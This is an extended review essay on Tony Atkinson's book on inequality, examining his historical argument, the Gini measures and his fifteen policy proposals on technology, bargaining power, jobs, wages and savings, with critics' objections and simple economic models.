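# Tony Atkinson's "Inequality: What Can Be Done?": its argument, its fifteen proposals and its reception

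## Why Atkinson believed that inequality could be reduced

In *Inequality: What Can Be Done?* (Harvard University Press, 2015), the British economist Tony Atkinson argues that the rise in income inequality in rich countries since about 1980 was not inevitable, and he sets out fifteen policies for reversing it. He designed the policies for the United Kingdom but intended them to be adaptable to other countries.

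Atkinson studied inequality throughout his career. He told The Independent that he first thought about it while volunteering as a young man in a poor hospital in Hamburg. He graduated as an economist in 1966 and became warden of Nuffield College, Oxford, in 1994. By 2015 he had published about fifty books and more than 350 scholarly articles, according to the French economist Thomas Piketty's review in The New York Review of Books, *Toward a New Radical Reformism*. Atkinson died in January 2017, while the economist Ravi Kanbur was writing a review of the book. In *Tony Atkinson and What Can Be Done About Inequality*, Kanbur (2017) called him the leading inequality analyst of the time.

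The book has three parts: a diagnosis, the proposals, and a discussion of whether a government could carry them out. The diagnosis takes up only the first third. Gamble, in *Tackling Inequality*, notes that this is the reverse of Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the 2014 bestseller that had put inequality at the centre of public debate. The last part answers the usual excuses for doing nothing. Roser, in *Inequality*, lists these as the claims that intervention will shrink the economy, that globalisation rules it out, and that the country cannot afford it.

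Atkinson believed that inequality could be reduced because it had fallen before. In the decades after 1945 it fell across much of Western Europe, and he argued that government policy was among the causes. From about 1980 governments undid many of those policies and inequality rose, a change he called the "inequality turn". He concluded that because policy had contributed to both the fall and the rise, it could reduce inequality again. The main point open to doubt is whether policy did contribute to both.

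### The measures

Atkinson's main measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all incomes are equal) to 100 (one person has all the income). It is half the average difference in income between all possible pairs of people, expressed as a percentage of the mean income. In a country with a mean income of £40,000 and a Gini of 33, the incomes of two people picked at random differ by £26,400 on average.

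Measured inequality depends on which income is counted. Market income is what a household receives from work and capital before taxes and benefits. Disposable income is what it has left after direct taxes and cash benefits, usually adjusted for household size, since a couple does not need twice the income of someone living alone. Financial News' *Taxes and benefits shrink UK top-to-bottom income gap* (2026) put the British Gini for market income at 47.1 in the year to March 2025. Cash benefits reduced it by 10.2 points and direct taxes by another 4.2, leaving 32.7 for disposable income, the headline figure in the Office for National Statistics' *Average household income, UK* (2026). Including indirect taxes such as VAT adds 3.3 points, and including services such as the National Health Service subtracts 9.1, which gives a final figure of 26.9.

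A larger government survey, *Households Below Average Income* (2026), gives a Gini of 33 for disposable income, or 37 after housing costs. It is also the main British source on poverty. A household is in relative poverty if its disposable income is less than 60 per cent of that year's median, the income of the person in the middle. About 16 per cent of people are in relative poverty, or 20 per cent after housing costs.

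The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as pay, and the capital share is the part that goes to owners as profit, interest and rent. Capital income is more concentrated than pay, so a rise in the capital share tends to widen the gap between households.

Atkinson (2015), in *Can we reduce income inequality in OECD countries?*, takes three points as the threshold for a substantial change in the Gini coefficient. Suppose that the state taxes all income at one rate, t, and pays some of the revenue back as an equal sum to everyone. The equal sum does not alter the differences between people's incomes, so the Gini for disposable income is (1 − t) times the Gini for market income, divided by the ratio of average disposable to average market income. If the market Gini is 50 and the ratio stays at 0.8, raising the tax rate by five percentage points lowers the Gini by 0.5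 × 5 ÷ 0.8, or about three points. Atkinson chose this threshold because any finance minister would struggle to get a tax rise of that size through.

### The post-war fall and the inequality turn

By that test the post-war fall was large. Atkinson (2014), in *After Piketty?*, reports drops of four points or more in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the UK. In the 2015 article he puts the falls in France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands between 1945 and 1979 at 5 to 10 points. He also says there that the Norwegian figures do not go back far enough for a calculation, so it is safer to count seven countries than eight. The richest 1 per cent's share of personal wealth fell further between 1945 and the late 1970s, from 39 to 26 per cent in Denmark, from 33 to 22 per cent in France and from 38 to 17 per cent in Sweden.

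Atkinson names three causes of the fall in inequality. First, governments expanded the welfare state and paid for it with progressive income taxes. Second, capital income became less unequal, partly because the labour share was rising and partly because more people came to own assets, in Britain often a house. Third, governments intervened in pay. The Netherlands raised its minimum wage substantially in 1974. British incomes policy in 1975 allowed everyone a rise of £6 a week, which was a much larger percentage increase for a cleaner than for a manager. Equal pay laws narrowed the gap between men and women. Between 1968 and 1977, pay at the bottom decile in Britain rose by a fifth relative to the median.

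Most of this reversed after 1980. Governments cut benefits, the labour share fell and pay became more unequal. In an interview with Prospect, *Inequality and what can be done about it*, Atkinson said that welfare cuts probably explained a substantial part of the rise in British inequality, citing the fall in pensions relative to earnings and the abolition of earnings-related unemployment benefit. Wealth is a partial exception, because its distribution stopped becoming more equal but the earlier gains were not really reversed. From the early 1980s to the 2000s, the top 1 per cent's share of wealth rose by only one to two and a half percentage points in France, Sweden and the UK.

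This alone does not prove that policy reduced inequality. Growth was also fast after the war and unemployment very low, and thirty years of data from a handful of similar countries are too little to separate those influences from deliberate policy. Not every trend was toward equality, since top earnings rose in Britain from the mid-1950s to the mid-1960s, in the middle of the supposed golden age. The evidence is strongest for redistribution, because household surveys can be used to calculate how far taxes and benefits lower the Gini coefficient. Even this calculation falls short of proof, because it ignores that people would presumably have saved more and retired later without a state pension.

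The comparison between countries is better evidence. New technology and foreign competition affected both Britain and the United States, yet between 1978 and 1990 the Gini coefficient rose by 10 points in Britain and by about 3 in the United States. The pay gap, however, widened more in the United States. In West Germany market incomes became much more unequal, but for a long time taxes and benefits kept disposable incomes from doing the same. These differences had national causes, and policy is the obvious candidate. Atkinson was more careful than some of his admirers, writing that the differences reflect "national specificities or policy choices".

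Atkinson only partly agreed with Piketty, who stresses that the world wars reduced inequality by destroying fortunes and levelling incomes. If the wars were the main cause, a peacetime government would have little to copy. Atkinson recalled that people in the early 1920s, angry about profiteers, assumed that war made things more unequal. Denmark seems harder to explain by war, because its Gini coefficient was stable through the 1950s and 1960s and then fell steeply, a generation after the Second World War.

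The record is reasonably good evidence that policy can move the Gini by several points. It is less certain that the same policies would work today, and Atkinson himself says that with globalisation and a stagnant Europe they may be neither desirable nor possible.

Britain's Gini for disposable income has fallen by two points since the book came out, from 34.7 in the year to March 2015, according to the ONS. This is short of Atkinson's threshold. The Gini for market income has fallen by more, about four points, so direct taxes and cash benefits now reduce the Gini by about 14 points, compared with nearly 17 before. The latest year's figures are less reliable than the earlier ones because the survey's sample was cut sharply. On these figures, pessimists who expected market incomes to keep growing more unequal were wrong, but it is unclear whether any policy was responsible.

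Atkinson thought much of the reduction in inequality had to come from changes in market incomes. Prospect's interviewer cites the book's estimate that returning to the inequality of the mid-1960s through income tax alone would require a rise of 16 per cent. If this means percentage points, it agrees with the formula above, since 0.5 × 16 ÷ 0.8 gives 10 points of Gini, the size of the British increase. No government is going to raise income tax that much, so the proposals cover technology, pay and ownership as well as tax.

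### Certificates and races

Atkinson argues that governments should reduce income inequality as well as equalise opportunity, and he explains why with an analogy from swimming. Any number of people can earn a swimming certificate, so equal opportunity there means that everyone gets to learn. In a swimming race, everyone may have an equal chance to take part, but the prizes are unequal and most swimmers win nothing. He thinks economic life is more often like the race. A fair start doesn't determine how big the gap between the first and last prizes should be, and he thinks the gap is too big.

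The analogy shows that equal opportunity does not settle the matter, but Atkinson offers less support for the claim that the prizes are too unequal. He accepts that some inequality may serve the common good, and takes the enthusiasm for Piketty's book as a sign that many people think the present level does not, though book sales are weak evidence of public opinion.

He also declines to say how much inequality would be right. He argues that people who disagree about that can still agree that inequality should be reduced. Here he follows the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, whose *The Idea of Justice* is about reducing injustice rather than describing a perfectly just society. This is a sensible way to build support, but it gets harder once a reform has losers. Someone then has to decide how much a one-point fall in the Gini coefficient is worth, and agreeing that inequality should fall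 doesn't settle that.

### Is the gap the right target?

Law & Liberty's *Boringly Familiar and Wildly Utopian*, a hostile review, complains that the book contains no moral argument against inequality. This is close to true. In the 2015 article, Atkinson calls the wish to reduce inequality a presumption and chooses not to go over the reasons for it.

Philosophers have a sharper version of the complaint. In *Inequality*, a review of the book for philosophers, Fourie (2016) cites two of its classic sources, Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* and Derek Parfit's *Equality and Priority*. Frankfurt held that what matters is whether each person has enough, and that it is not wrong in itself for some people to have more than others. Parfit distinguished caring about the gap between people from giving priority to the worse off, which does not require caring about the gap. On either view,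 one might say that the real problem is poverty and that focusing on inequality distracts from it.

Atkinson's best answer is practical, and he gave it to Prospect in reply to the American economist Martin Feldstein, who wants policy to concentrate on poverty. Either the people just above the poverty line or the people at the top must pay for ending poverty, so top incomes affect what a government can do for the poor. This argument should persuade even a follower of Frankfurt. But it is a reason to tax the rich while there are poor people to help, and it does not explain why a narrower gap would be good in a country where everyone had enough.

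Law & Liberty's reviewer also criticises the data. Atkinson admits that two articles in the same issue of a journal disagreed about whether the United States is more unequal than Japan. The reviewer argues that if experts cannot settle that question, the rational course is to wait and see. Atkinson compares data to the windows of a house, each giving a partial view of the inside. The very rich do not answer surveys, and tax records have faults of their own. I think this is enough for his purposes, because conflicting sources matter much less for following one country over time than for ranking countries, and a rise of 10 points is hard to explain by the choice of survey.

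The same reviewer objects that a relative poverty line guarantees poverty by definition, because some people will always be below the median however rich a country becomes. This is mistaken, because the line is set at 60 per cent of the median, and it is possible for everyone to have an income above that. The poverty rate does stay the same if all incomes double, but a relative measure is meant to work that way.

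Prospect's *What we should really do about inequality* (2015) objects that economists and the public mean different things by inequality. The public worries about people at the extremes, children without prospects and the undeserving super-rich, but to lower the Gini coefficient much, a government has to squeeze the middle and make bus drivers better off relative to headteachers.

This is half right as a point about the Gini. Moving £1 from one person to a poorer one lowers the index in proportion to the number of places between them in the income ranking. A pound moved from the 99th percentile to the 1st lowers it more than twice as much as a pound moved from the 80th to the 40th, so policies aimed at the extremes do have a noticeable effect. But most people are in the middle, so a large fall probably requires moving some of their money too. And because only rank counts, taking a pound from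 a billionaire lowers the Gini barely more than taking one from a City solicitor. The ONS warns that differently shaped distributions can have the same Gini, and it also publishes other measures, including the share of income going to the top 1 per cent. Atkinson did much the same in his historical work, using top income shares and poverty rates alongside the Gini.

Prospect's reviewer also says that the Gini takes no account of desert, since a fortune counts the same whether its owner worked for it, inherited it or stole it. Better statistics will not fix that. If people are angry about unearned money, a programme for narrowing income gaps in general does not quite address their complaint, and Atkinson has little reply because he refuses to say which inequalities are unjust. The reviewer is less convincing on 1977, the most equal year in Atkinson's British figures. Voters did turn against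 the policies of that time, but they were rejecting inflation and an 83 per cent top tax rate along with the narrow income gaps, so their votes are weak evidence of what they thought about the gaps alone.

### The fifteen proposals

The table shortens Atkinson's wording in *The 15 Proposals from Tony Atkinson's 'Inequality'*. Proposal 14 is an alternative to proposal 13.

| No. | Proposal |
|---|---|
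| 1 | Steer technological change towards innovation that makes workers more employable |
| 2 | Rebalance power through competition policy, union law and a Social and Economic Council |
| 3 | A target for unemployment, with guaranteed public jobs at the minimum wage |
| 4 | A national pay policy: a minimum wage set at a living wage, and a code for pay above it |
| 5 | National savings bonds with a guaranteed positive real return, up to a limit per person |
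| 6 | A capital endowment for everyone on reaching adulthood |
| 7 | A public Investment Authority holding shares and property for the state |
| 8 | A more progressive income tax, with a top rate of 65 per cent and a broader base |
| 9 | An Earned Income Discount on the first band of earnings |
| 10 | A progressive lifetime capital receipts tax on gifts and inheritances |
| 11 | A proportional or progressive property tax on up-to-date values |
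| 12 | A substantial, taxable Child Benefit for every child |
| 13 | A national participation income alongside existing benefits |
| 14 | Alternative to 13: renewed social insurance, with higher benefits and wider coverage |
| 15 | Development aid from rich countries at 1 per cent of gross national income |

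## Technology, bargaining power and the division of income between labour and capital

Proposals 1 and 2 concern how national income divides between pay and profit before the state taxes it. Atkinson thought the gains from growth increasingly came as profits, which go mainly to the better off, and he wanted governments to influence two causes of this, technology and bargaining power.

### Capital that helps workers and capital that replaces them

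In the textbook model a country's output is F(K, L), where K is its stock of capital, such as machines and buildings, and L is the number of workers. If markets are perfectly competitive, the wage w equals what one more worker would add to output, and the return r equals what one more unit of capital would add. Total wages are wL and total profits are rK.

More capital has two opposite effects on the capital share. There is more capital earning a return, but the rate of return, r, falls relative to the wage, w, because capital is less scarce. Which effect is larger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily firms can use capital in place of labour. A 1 per cent increase in capital per worker raises w/r by 1/σ per cent. If σ is 1 (the Cobb-Douglas case), the effects cancel and the shares stay the same. As capital accumulates, the capital share rises if σ is above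 1 and falls if it is below 1.

Piketty explains the recent rise in the capital share by an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1. This is a weak point because most of the literature assumes that the elasticity is below 1, as Korinek and Stiglitz (2020) point out in *Steering Technological Progress*.

Atkinson also used a model, suggested by the former US Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers in *Economic Possibilities for Our Children* (2014), in which the capital share can rise whatever the elasticity. Output is F(K1, AL + BK2), where K1 is capital that people work with, such as a delivery van, and K2 is capital that does the work itself, such as a robot. L is the number of workers, A is the amount of work each worker does, and B is the amount each unit of K2 does.

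A unit of work costs w/A from a person and r/B from a robot. Firms therefore use robots only if r/B is no higher than w/A, or equivalently, once w/r has reached A/B. While capital is scarce, w/r is too low for this and the textbook model applies. As capital accumulates, w/r rises to A/B and stops there, because any further rise in wages would lead firms to replace workers until wages came back down. From then on, the ratio of the wage share to the capital share, wL/rK, equals (A/B)/(K/L), so it falls whenever capital per worker rises.

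Suppose, using invented numbers, that output before robots enter follows a Cobb-Douglas function with a capital share of one third, and that A/B is 20. Total wages are then twice total profits, so w/r is twice K/L. Robots enter when w/r reaches 20, which happens when K/L reaches 10.

| Capital per worker (K/L) | Output per worker | Wage | Wage share | Wage share if A is twice as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
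| 10 | 100 | 100 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 20 | 133 | 100 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 40 | 200 | 100 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Output per worker doubles from the top row to the bottom row, and the owners of capital get the whole gain. If A is twice as high, robots are used only once K/L reaches 20. The wage share is then still two thirds, and the wage is double what it would be with the original A. At the same K/L, doubling B instead of A would raise output by about a fifth and cut the wage by about a fifth.

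The pattern in the United States is a little like the one in the table. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek reports that real output per person has roughly doubled since 1980, while the median real wage has grown by barely 10 per cent. But the model has only one kind of worker, and in America pay at the top has grown much faster than pay in the middle. Part of the gap between growth in output and growth in the median wage therefore reflects higher pay for top earners, which could have happened without robots.

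### Proposal 1: choosing the direction of technology

How productive robots and workers are depends on investment decisions. Atkinson argued in 2014 that robots became worth using because people chose to invest in them, and that the same money could have gone into making workers more productive. He also thought that owners have a reason besides cost to favour robots, because replacing workers reduces the risk of industrial conflict. He therefore wanted policy-makers to steer innovation in workers' favour, especially where human contact is part of a service.

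Atkinson had worked on the theory of technological change since the 1960s. Economists then usually assumed that new technology raised productivity equally at every ratio of capital to labour. In a 1969 article, Atkinson and Stiglitz argued that progress is mostly local, improving the technique in use and perhaps some similar ones, for example because firms learn by doing. Acemoglu, in *Localised and Biased Technologies* (2015), illustrates this with farming, where better tractors and mechanical harvesters do little for a country that has hardly any machinery. If learning is local, a firm that installs robots helps to make robots better, so today's choice of technique affects which techniques are worth using later.

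Acemoglu also points out that Atkinson and Stiglitz, in their 1969 article, saw that researchers must decide which technique to improve but had no model of how firms make that decision. Other economists were already working on that question, following John Hicks, who wrote in 1932 that when a factor of production becomes expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. According to *Directed technological change* (2025), a history of the idea, economists then largely neglected it for decades and have only recently revived it to study problems such as climate change and the effect of AI on work.

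A government can influence A and B through the research it funds. In an article for Foreign Affairs, Atkinson (2015) suggested moving public money from driverless cars, which would probably reduce jobs, to technology that helps old people stay in their own homes, which would increase the demand for carers.

It can also do so through the services it buys and the people it employs. Drones might be the cheapest way to deliver meals to the housebound, Atkinson told Prospect, but for many old people the visit is an important part of the service. If councils required a person to bring the meal, demand for labour would be higher. In the model, A is higher when people value human contact, because a delivery by a person then counts for more than one by drone. Atkinson concluded that austerity shifts income from workers to capital when it removes the human element from public services.

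Atkinson extended the argument to private markets. Shoppers often buy a product together with advice or reassurance, and when the two are sold only together, competition may not produce the right mix. He thought a driverless taxi was a worse service because passengers had no driver to talk to. Plenty of passengers would disagree, and they can choose for themselves. The argument is stronger for meals on wheels, where the council chooses for the recipients. But a council with a fixed budget can afford fewer meals if it uses people rather than machines to deliver them, so it should find out how much recipients value the visit.

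### Can governments steer technology?

Kanbur thinks Proposal 1 is perhaps the most radical of the fifteen. Economists usually take technology as given, work out what it does to wages and then propose taxes and benefits to offset the harm. Atkinson wanted governments to act earlier, through departments that do not normally deal with social justice. Kanbur adds that state support made technologies such as the internet possible, and that economic theory gives reasons to intervene for efficiency alone.

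Prospect's reviewer also considers this Atkinson's most original suggestion but doubts that it would work. Governments may be unable to reshape technology to suit their distributional aims. They give in easily to organised disruption, so taxi drivers, who had mobilised against Uber, might get them to hold back driverless cars. An effective policy would also have to be global, and the reviewer sees no chance of that.

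There is serious doubt about whether governments can direct technology to change the distribution of income. The internet is good evidence that they can help to create a technology, but its early funders were not trying to change the distribution of income and could hardly have predicted how it would. The effects of even modest inventions are hard to judge. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that navigation systems let people with little knowledge of a city work as drivers, which sounds good for labour. Ride-hailing platforms also made drivers more productive by cutting the time they spent looking for passengers, but the platforms seem to have reduced drivers' earnings and the value of experienced drivers' skills.

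The elasticity of substitution helps to explain this. Making each worker more productive is like adding workers, and if the elasticity is below 1, it lowers wages relative to the return on capital. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that in that case a government trying to raise wages should favour innovations that make capital more productive. This advice conflicts only partly with raising A. Once robots compete directly with workers, a higher A raises the wage share whatever the elasticity between K1 and work. Wages can also fall relative to the return on capital without actually falling. With a capital share of one third, a higher A reduces wages themselves only if the elasticity is below one third. Still, a research council can't assume that every invention that makes workers more productive will raise the labour share.

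Atkinson's own example supports the reviewer's point about lobbying, since taxi drivers would welcome an end to state funding for driverless cars. Acemoglu gives a partial answer in *Distorted Innovation* (2023). He assumes that firms and scientists are better than governments at trying out new methods, but that the market can still push technology systematically in the wrong direction. On that view, a government needs to know only the direction of the market's bias, not which inventions will succeed. In a model by Stiglitz, the market produces too much labour-saving innovation and too much unemployment.

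The tax system also encourages firms to replace workers, according to Korinek and Stiglitz, because labour is the most heavily taxed factor of production. A firm can therefore gain by replacing a worker with a machine that is no more productive. Lower taxes on labour would correct this without requiring officials to judge particular technologies, and would leave less room for special pleading than research grants do. But they would also reduce revenue, which several of Atkinson's other proposals need.

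The objection that one country cannot steer technology alone applies to some of Atkinson's examples much more than others. If Britain stopped funding driverless cars, other countries would develop them and Britain would import them. But a British council can decide for itself who delivers its meals, and a country can fund technology for home care whatever others do. Proposal 1 is more convincing as a plan to develop and buy technology that complements workers than as a plan to hold back technology that replaces them.

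### How much steering is worth its cost

Korinek and Stiglitz build on the approach to public economics that Atkinson and Stiglitz set out in 1980. They show that a government that can transfer money freely should let firms maximise output and then redistribute the proceeds, even if it can also steer technology accurately. If it cannot make transfers at all and can only influence technology, it should accept some loss of output in exchange for higher wages.

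One of their examples, with numbers added here for illustration, shows that a mild limit on automation reduces output only slightly, while tighter limits reduce it by increasing amounts. Suppose that either capital or labour can do any task, and that capital makes up 40 per cent of the economy's combined resources. Output is highest if firms automate 40 per cent of tasks, and workers then receive 60 per cent of income. If the government limits automation to 30 per cent of tasks, the workers' share rises to 70 per cent and output falls by only about 2 per cent, so wages rise by about 14 per cent. With a limit of 20 per cent, output is about 9 per cent below its maximum, and wages are only about 7 per cent higher than under the 30 per cent limit. However, the calculation holds the capital stock fixed. Capital income falls by more than a quarter even under the milder limit, which would presumably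 discourage investment.

In a later version of the paper, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) find that steering technology is worth more where the social safety net is less efficient. This somewhat weakens Atkinson's case, at least in Britain, because Proposal 1 would be less necessary if his proposals on tax and social security worked well. It is more valuable as insurance against their failure, or in a country where large transfers are politically impossible. Korinek and Stiglitz also give a non-financial reason to protect work, which is that jobs give people identity and meaning.

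The main application is artificial intelligence. Korinek's article for the Institute for New Economic Thinking contrasts autonomous vehicles, which could eliminate millions of driving jobs, with AI assistants that guide less skilled workers through complicated tasks. Atkinson draws a similar contrast between driverless cars and help for old people at home. Korinek suggests that applicants for public research money could be required to assess how their innovations would affect different kinds of workers. This would be a practical way to start on Proposal 1.

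Some evidence supports the optimistic side of that contrast. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (2024) describes early experiments in which AI tools raised productivity and helped less able workers most, which would narrow pay gaps. But it also cites a study in which some doctors made worse decisions when they used AI to help with diagnosis, and judges that the current trend in AI favours automation.

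The experiments tested tools that assist a person. An AI system that can do the whole job alone is K2 in the robot model, and the same research can produce both kinds of technology. This is a difficulty for Proposal 1, because a government that funds AI to raise A may also raise B.

In their 2026 paper, Korinek and Stiglitz find that steering technology at first becomes more valuable as technology makes labour worth less. Beyond a certain point, the value of steering declines and the best policy shifts towards redistribution. Korinek therefore describes steering as a way to buy time. For the longer term, he suggests an income for everyone that grows with the economy's non-labour income, or public stakes in AI companies. Such stakes resemble the state fund that Atkinson proposed, which would own shares. If AI reduces the value of labour that far, Proposal 1 will matter less than Atkinson's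 proposals on ownership and social security.

### Proposal 2: market power and bargaining power

The robot model assumes perfect competition, in which no firm can set its own prices and no employer or union can influence pay. Atkinson thought this unrealistic. A firm with market power charges more than its costs, and the difference goes to its owners. If workers would receive two thirds of income under competition, a mark-up of 20 per cent over marginal cost reduces their share to about 56 per cent. The division of income also depends on how hard workers can bargain. Atkinson borrowed the term "countervailing power" from the economist J. K. Galbraith, who used it in the 1950s for power that offsets that of large firms.

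Under Proposal 2, competition authorities would explicitly consider how their decisions affect the distribution of income. The law would let trade unions represent workers on what Atkinson calls "level terms". Countries without a Social and Economic Council would set one up, bringing together employers, unions and other non-governmental bodies.

Atkinson's idea for competition policy has an American precedent. In Foreign Affairs, he recalled that Senator John Sherman, whose 1890 act outlawed monopolies, thought no problem more threatening than inequality of condition, wealth and opportunity. Atkinson's position on unions was a reaction to the British laws of the 1980s. He told Prospect that when he went through them, he was shocked to find one bill after another reducing union powers.

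Atkinson also thought that wider ownership of capital had not given more people control over it. A nineteenth-century mill owner ran the mill himself. Today millions of people own shares in companies through their pension funds but have no say in how those companies are run. Even a much more equal distribution of wealth would therefore leave decisions about technology and pay with a small number of people, so he wanted to change the balance of power directly.

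A standard objection is that such intervention makes the economy smaller. Atkinson replied, in an interview with Parramore (*So What Can We Do About Inequality?*), that this objection assumes a competitive economy. Where corporations have monopoly power and workers have little power to offset it, the economy is already inefficient, and some measures can make it both fairer and more productive. His reply is convincing for competition policy, since a monopolist keeps prices high by producing less. It is less certain for unions. A union can raise pay without reducing employment if one employer dominates the local labour market, but elsewhere higher pay may well mean fewer jobs.

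Prospect's reviewer agrees that workers need countervailing power but doubts that stronger unions are the best way to provide it, and notes that the public holds unions in low regard. The reviewer prefers broadly representative company boards on the German model, tougher competition rules, and taxes on profits from market power. Atkinson also wanted tougher competition policy, so he and the reviewer disagree mostly about unions.

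Stronger unions could also speed up automation. In the robot model, firms start to replace people once wages rise above A/B times the return on capital. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when workers have market power, firms choose technology that makes them easier to replace, even if production becomes less efficient. Atkinson also cited research suggesting that technological change had itself weakened the unions. Proposal 2 therefore depends to some extent on Proposal 1, or on giving workers a say in the choice of technology as well as in pay. Korinek and Stiglitz think that works councils with such a say would steer technology in their members' favour, though this might do little for people without a job.

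Atkinson warned that a higher labour share does not necessarily reduce inequality between households. Suppose that the Gini coefficient is 40 for pay and 80 for capital income, and that the same people come top in both. If 5 per cent of national income moved from profits to pay, and the distribution of each stayed the same, the Gini for market income would fall by 0.05 × (80 − 40), or two points. This is less than the three points that he counted as substantial, even though the shift is large. Retired people who live on private pensions would lose from the shift, and households without work would gain nothing directly. Executive salaries count as pay, so inequality could even rise if most of the extra money went to executives.

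## Jobs, pay and the ownership of wealth

A higher labour share does little for people who have no job, very low pay or no savings. Proposals 3 and 4 would guarantee work and raise the lowest wages. Proposals 5 to 7 would give small savers, young adults and the state more of the country's wealth. Proposals 10 and 11 would collect more tax from people who inherit large sums or own expensive homes.

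### Guaranteed jobs

In his Foreign Affairs article *How to Spread Wealth*, Atkinson (2015) recalls that unemployment in Britain fell to around 1 per cent after the Second World War, and that people were horrified by the prospect of 2.5 per cent. By 2015 the rate was over 5 per cent and there was no outcry. He wanted governments to set a target for unemployment, as many do for inflation, and to offer a public job at the minimum wage to anyone who wanted one.

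The target concerns involuntary unemployment. In a 2015 review, Danny Yee quotes Atkinson's view that involuntary unemployment matters more than the number of people in work, because many now combine part-time, temporary and self-employed work. On that view, policy should address the person who wants five days of work a week and can find only two, but not the parent who chooses to work two.

Governments had tried to reduce unemployment by making the labour market more flexible. Atkinson thought this had failed because it dealt almost entirely with the supply of labour, whereas a government that hires people adds to demand. At the minimum wage of April 2026, £12.71 an hour, a 35-hour-a-week job costs about £23,000 a year, so 100,000 jobs would cost taxpayers £2.3 billion a year in wages. Training and supervision would add to that, and savings on benefits would reduce it.

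The job guarantee would probably have only a modest effect on inequality. Atkinson told Prospect that unemployment affects the distribution of income less than it did in the 1930s, because more of the unemployed have a working partner or some savings, but that he considered it a problem in itself. In his 2014 article, he cites an estimate that a quarter to a third of working-age Europeans in poverty already had work, and therefore proposes that guaranteed jobs should pay a living wage. In the book, he proposes the minimum wage instead, which would equal a living wage only if the government also adopted Proposal 4.

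Prospect's reviewer calls the job guarantee "a terrible idea", arguing that Britain has never been short of unappealing jobs. The reviewer's more serious objection is that the new jobs would be in social services, and a policy that assumes anyone can do this work lowers the status of the people who do it now.

The first argument is good in a boom but much weaker in a recession, or in a town that has lost its main employer. FitzRoy (2018) cites research finding that only about 60 per cent of British workers had good jobs, meaning reasonably secure work at the living wage or above. This supports the reviewer's description of the labour market, but it also means that a guaranteed job at a living wage would be better than what many people already had.

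Atkinson partly anticipated the second argument. In his 2014 article, he accepted that the guarantee would need a lot of training and "imaginative personnel policies". Training would help someone who has never worked in a care home, but it would not help much with someone who keeps failing to turn up, and Atkinson did not explain in the article whether such a person could be dismissed. If they could not, the reviewer is right about the effect on colleagues, and if they could, the guarantee needs conditions and someone to enforce them.

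Atkinson also told those who thought the plan unaffordable that it was no more outlandish than treating some banks as too big to fail. This is a fair debating point, but an expensive commitment to banks does not justify the expense of the plan.

An economics lecturer in New Zealand raises a different problem with the job guarantee in *Book Review* (2017). Employers in elderly care already struggle to fill jobs at around the minimum wage, even though people are out of work. To attract the unemployed, the public jobs would have to be easier or have more convenient hours. People might then leave ordinary minimum-wage jobs to qualify. Some of this would be welcome, since private employers would have to improve their own jobs. But a care home with a fixed budget from the council could not easily do so, and might lose its staff. The government could prevent most of the switching by restricting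 the offer to people who had been unemployed for, for example, six months, but the guarantee would then exclude anyone unemployed for less time.

### The living wage and the pay code

Proposal 4 would raise the legal minimum wage to a living wage. Employers would pay at first, then recover some of the cost through higher prices. The lowest-paid workers would gain, but household inequality would fall less than pay inequality, because many low-paid people live with someone who earns more.

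The usual objection is that the market sets wages and that ethics cannot change them. Atkinson replied that supply and demand often set only an upper and a lower limit. He drew on the job search model, in which workers and firms take time to find each other. Suppose that a worker would accept any wage above £10 an hour and that her work is worth £16 an hour to the firm. Both sides are better off at any wage in between than if she left and they had to start searching again. The £6 is the surplus from the match, and they have to divide it somehow. In symbols, the wage is

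w = b + β(y − b)

where b is the least she would accept, y is what her work is worth to the firm, and β is her share of the surplus. If β is one third she earns £12, and if it is two thirds she earns £14. Market conditions largely determine b and y, but β also depends on bargaining, custom and law. Atkinson wanted ethical principles to influence it. The same range exists at the top. He quoted a former chief executive of Shell, who said that he would have run the company no worse for half the pay and no better for double.

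This shows that the law can sometimes raise pay without destroying jobs, but not by how much. A minimum wage of £14 would raise this worker's pay, but it would end a job where the work is worth only £13. Firms create jobs because they expect to keep part of the surplus, so if workers get more of it, firms will advertise fewer vacancies, even if no existing job disappears.

The lecturer in *Book Review* thinks that a living wage works well only while some employers do not pay it, and that a higher legal minimum reduces employment. Britain's minimum wage has since almost doubled, from £6.50 in early 2015 to £12.71 in April 2026, rising much faster than prices. Yet unemployment fell during the first few years of the increases, so they probably did not destroy jobs on a large scale, though smaller losses are possible.

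Atkinson gave the Conservative government too much credit when he told Parramore in 2015 that it had adopted the living wage as policy. The government had announced a higher minimum wage and called it the National Living Wage, but it set the rate in relation to median earnings, while campaigners calculate theirs from the cost of living. In April 2026 the campaigners' rate outside London was £13.45, still 74p above the legal minimum.

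A higher minimum wage could also encourage firms to automate, as in the robot model. This was one reason Atkinson wanted guaranteed jobs as well. He also hoped that some employers would respond to higher wages by making their workers more productive.

For pay above the minimum, Atkinson proposed a code of practice. As he described it in the 2014 article, firms would have to adopt an ethical pay policy before they could sell to public bodies. The policy would limit the gap between the highest and lowest pay and address inequality between men and women and between age groups. Women made up only about one in six of the top 1 per cent of earners in Britain. Between 2008 and 2013, median full-time pay fell in real terms by 2 per cent for workers aged 60 and over, but by more than 10 per cent for those aged 22 to 29.

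The Social and Economic Council in Proposal 2 would help to settle the code. According to a review published by the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), such councils are outdated because they suited an economy and a union movement that hardly exist any more. Atkinson pointed out in slides for a London School of Economics lecture that 22 EU countries had one. Public purchasing may matter more than the council, since a firm that wants a government contract has a reason to comply with the code. But the code would have to cover contractors' staff, or a firm could narrow its pay gap by outsourcing its cleaning.

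### A better return for small savers

Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* stresses that the return on capital exceeds the growth rate of the economy. Atkinson told *Prospect* that this puzzled pensioners, who wrote to him that their savings earned 0.5 per cent. Piketty measures what capital earns in the economy as a whole, but savers get what is left after banks and fund managers take their fees and margins. Atkinson had learned from his teacher James Meade, a Nobel Prize-winning economist, that small fortunes earn lower returns than large ones.

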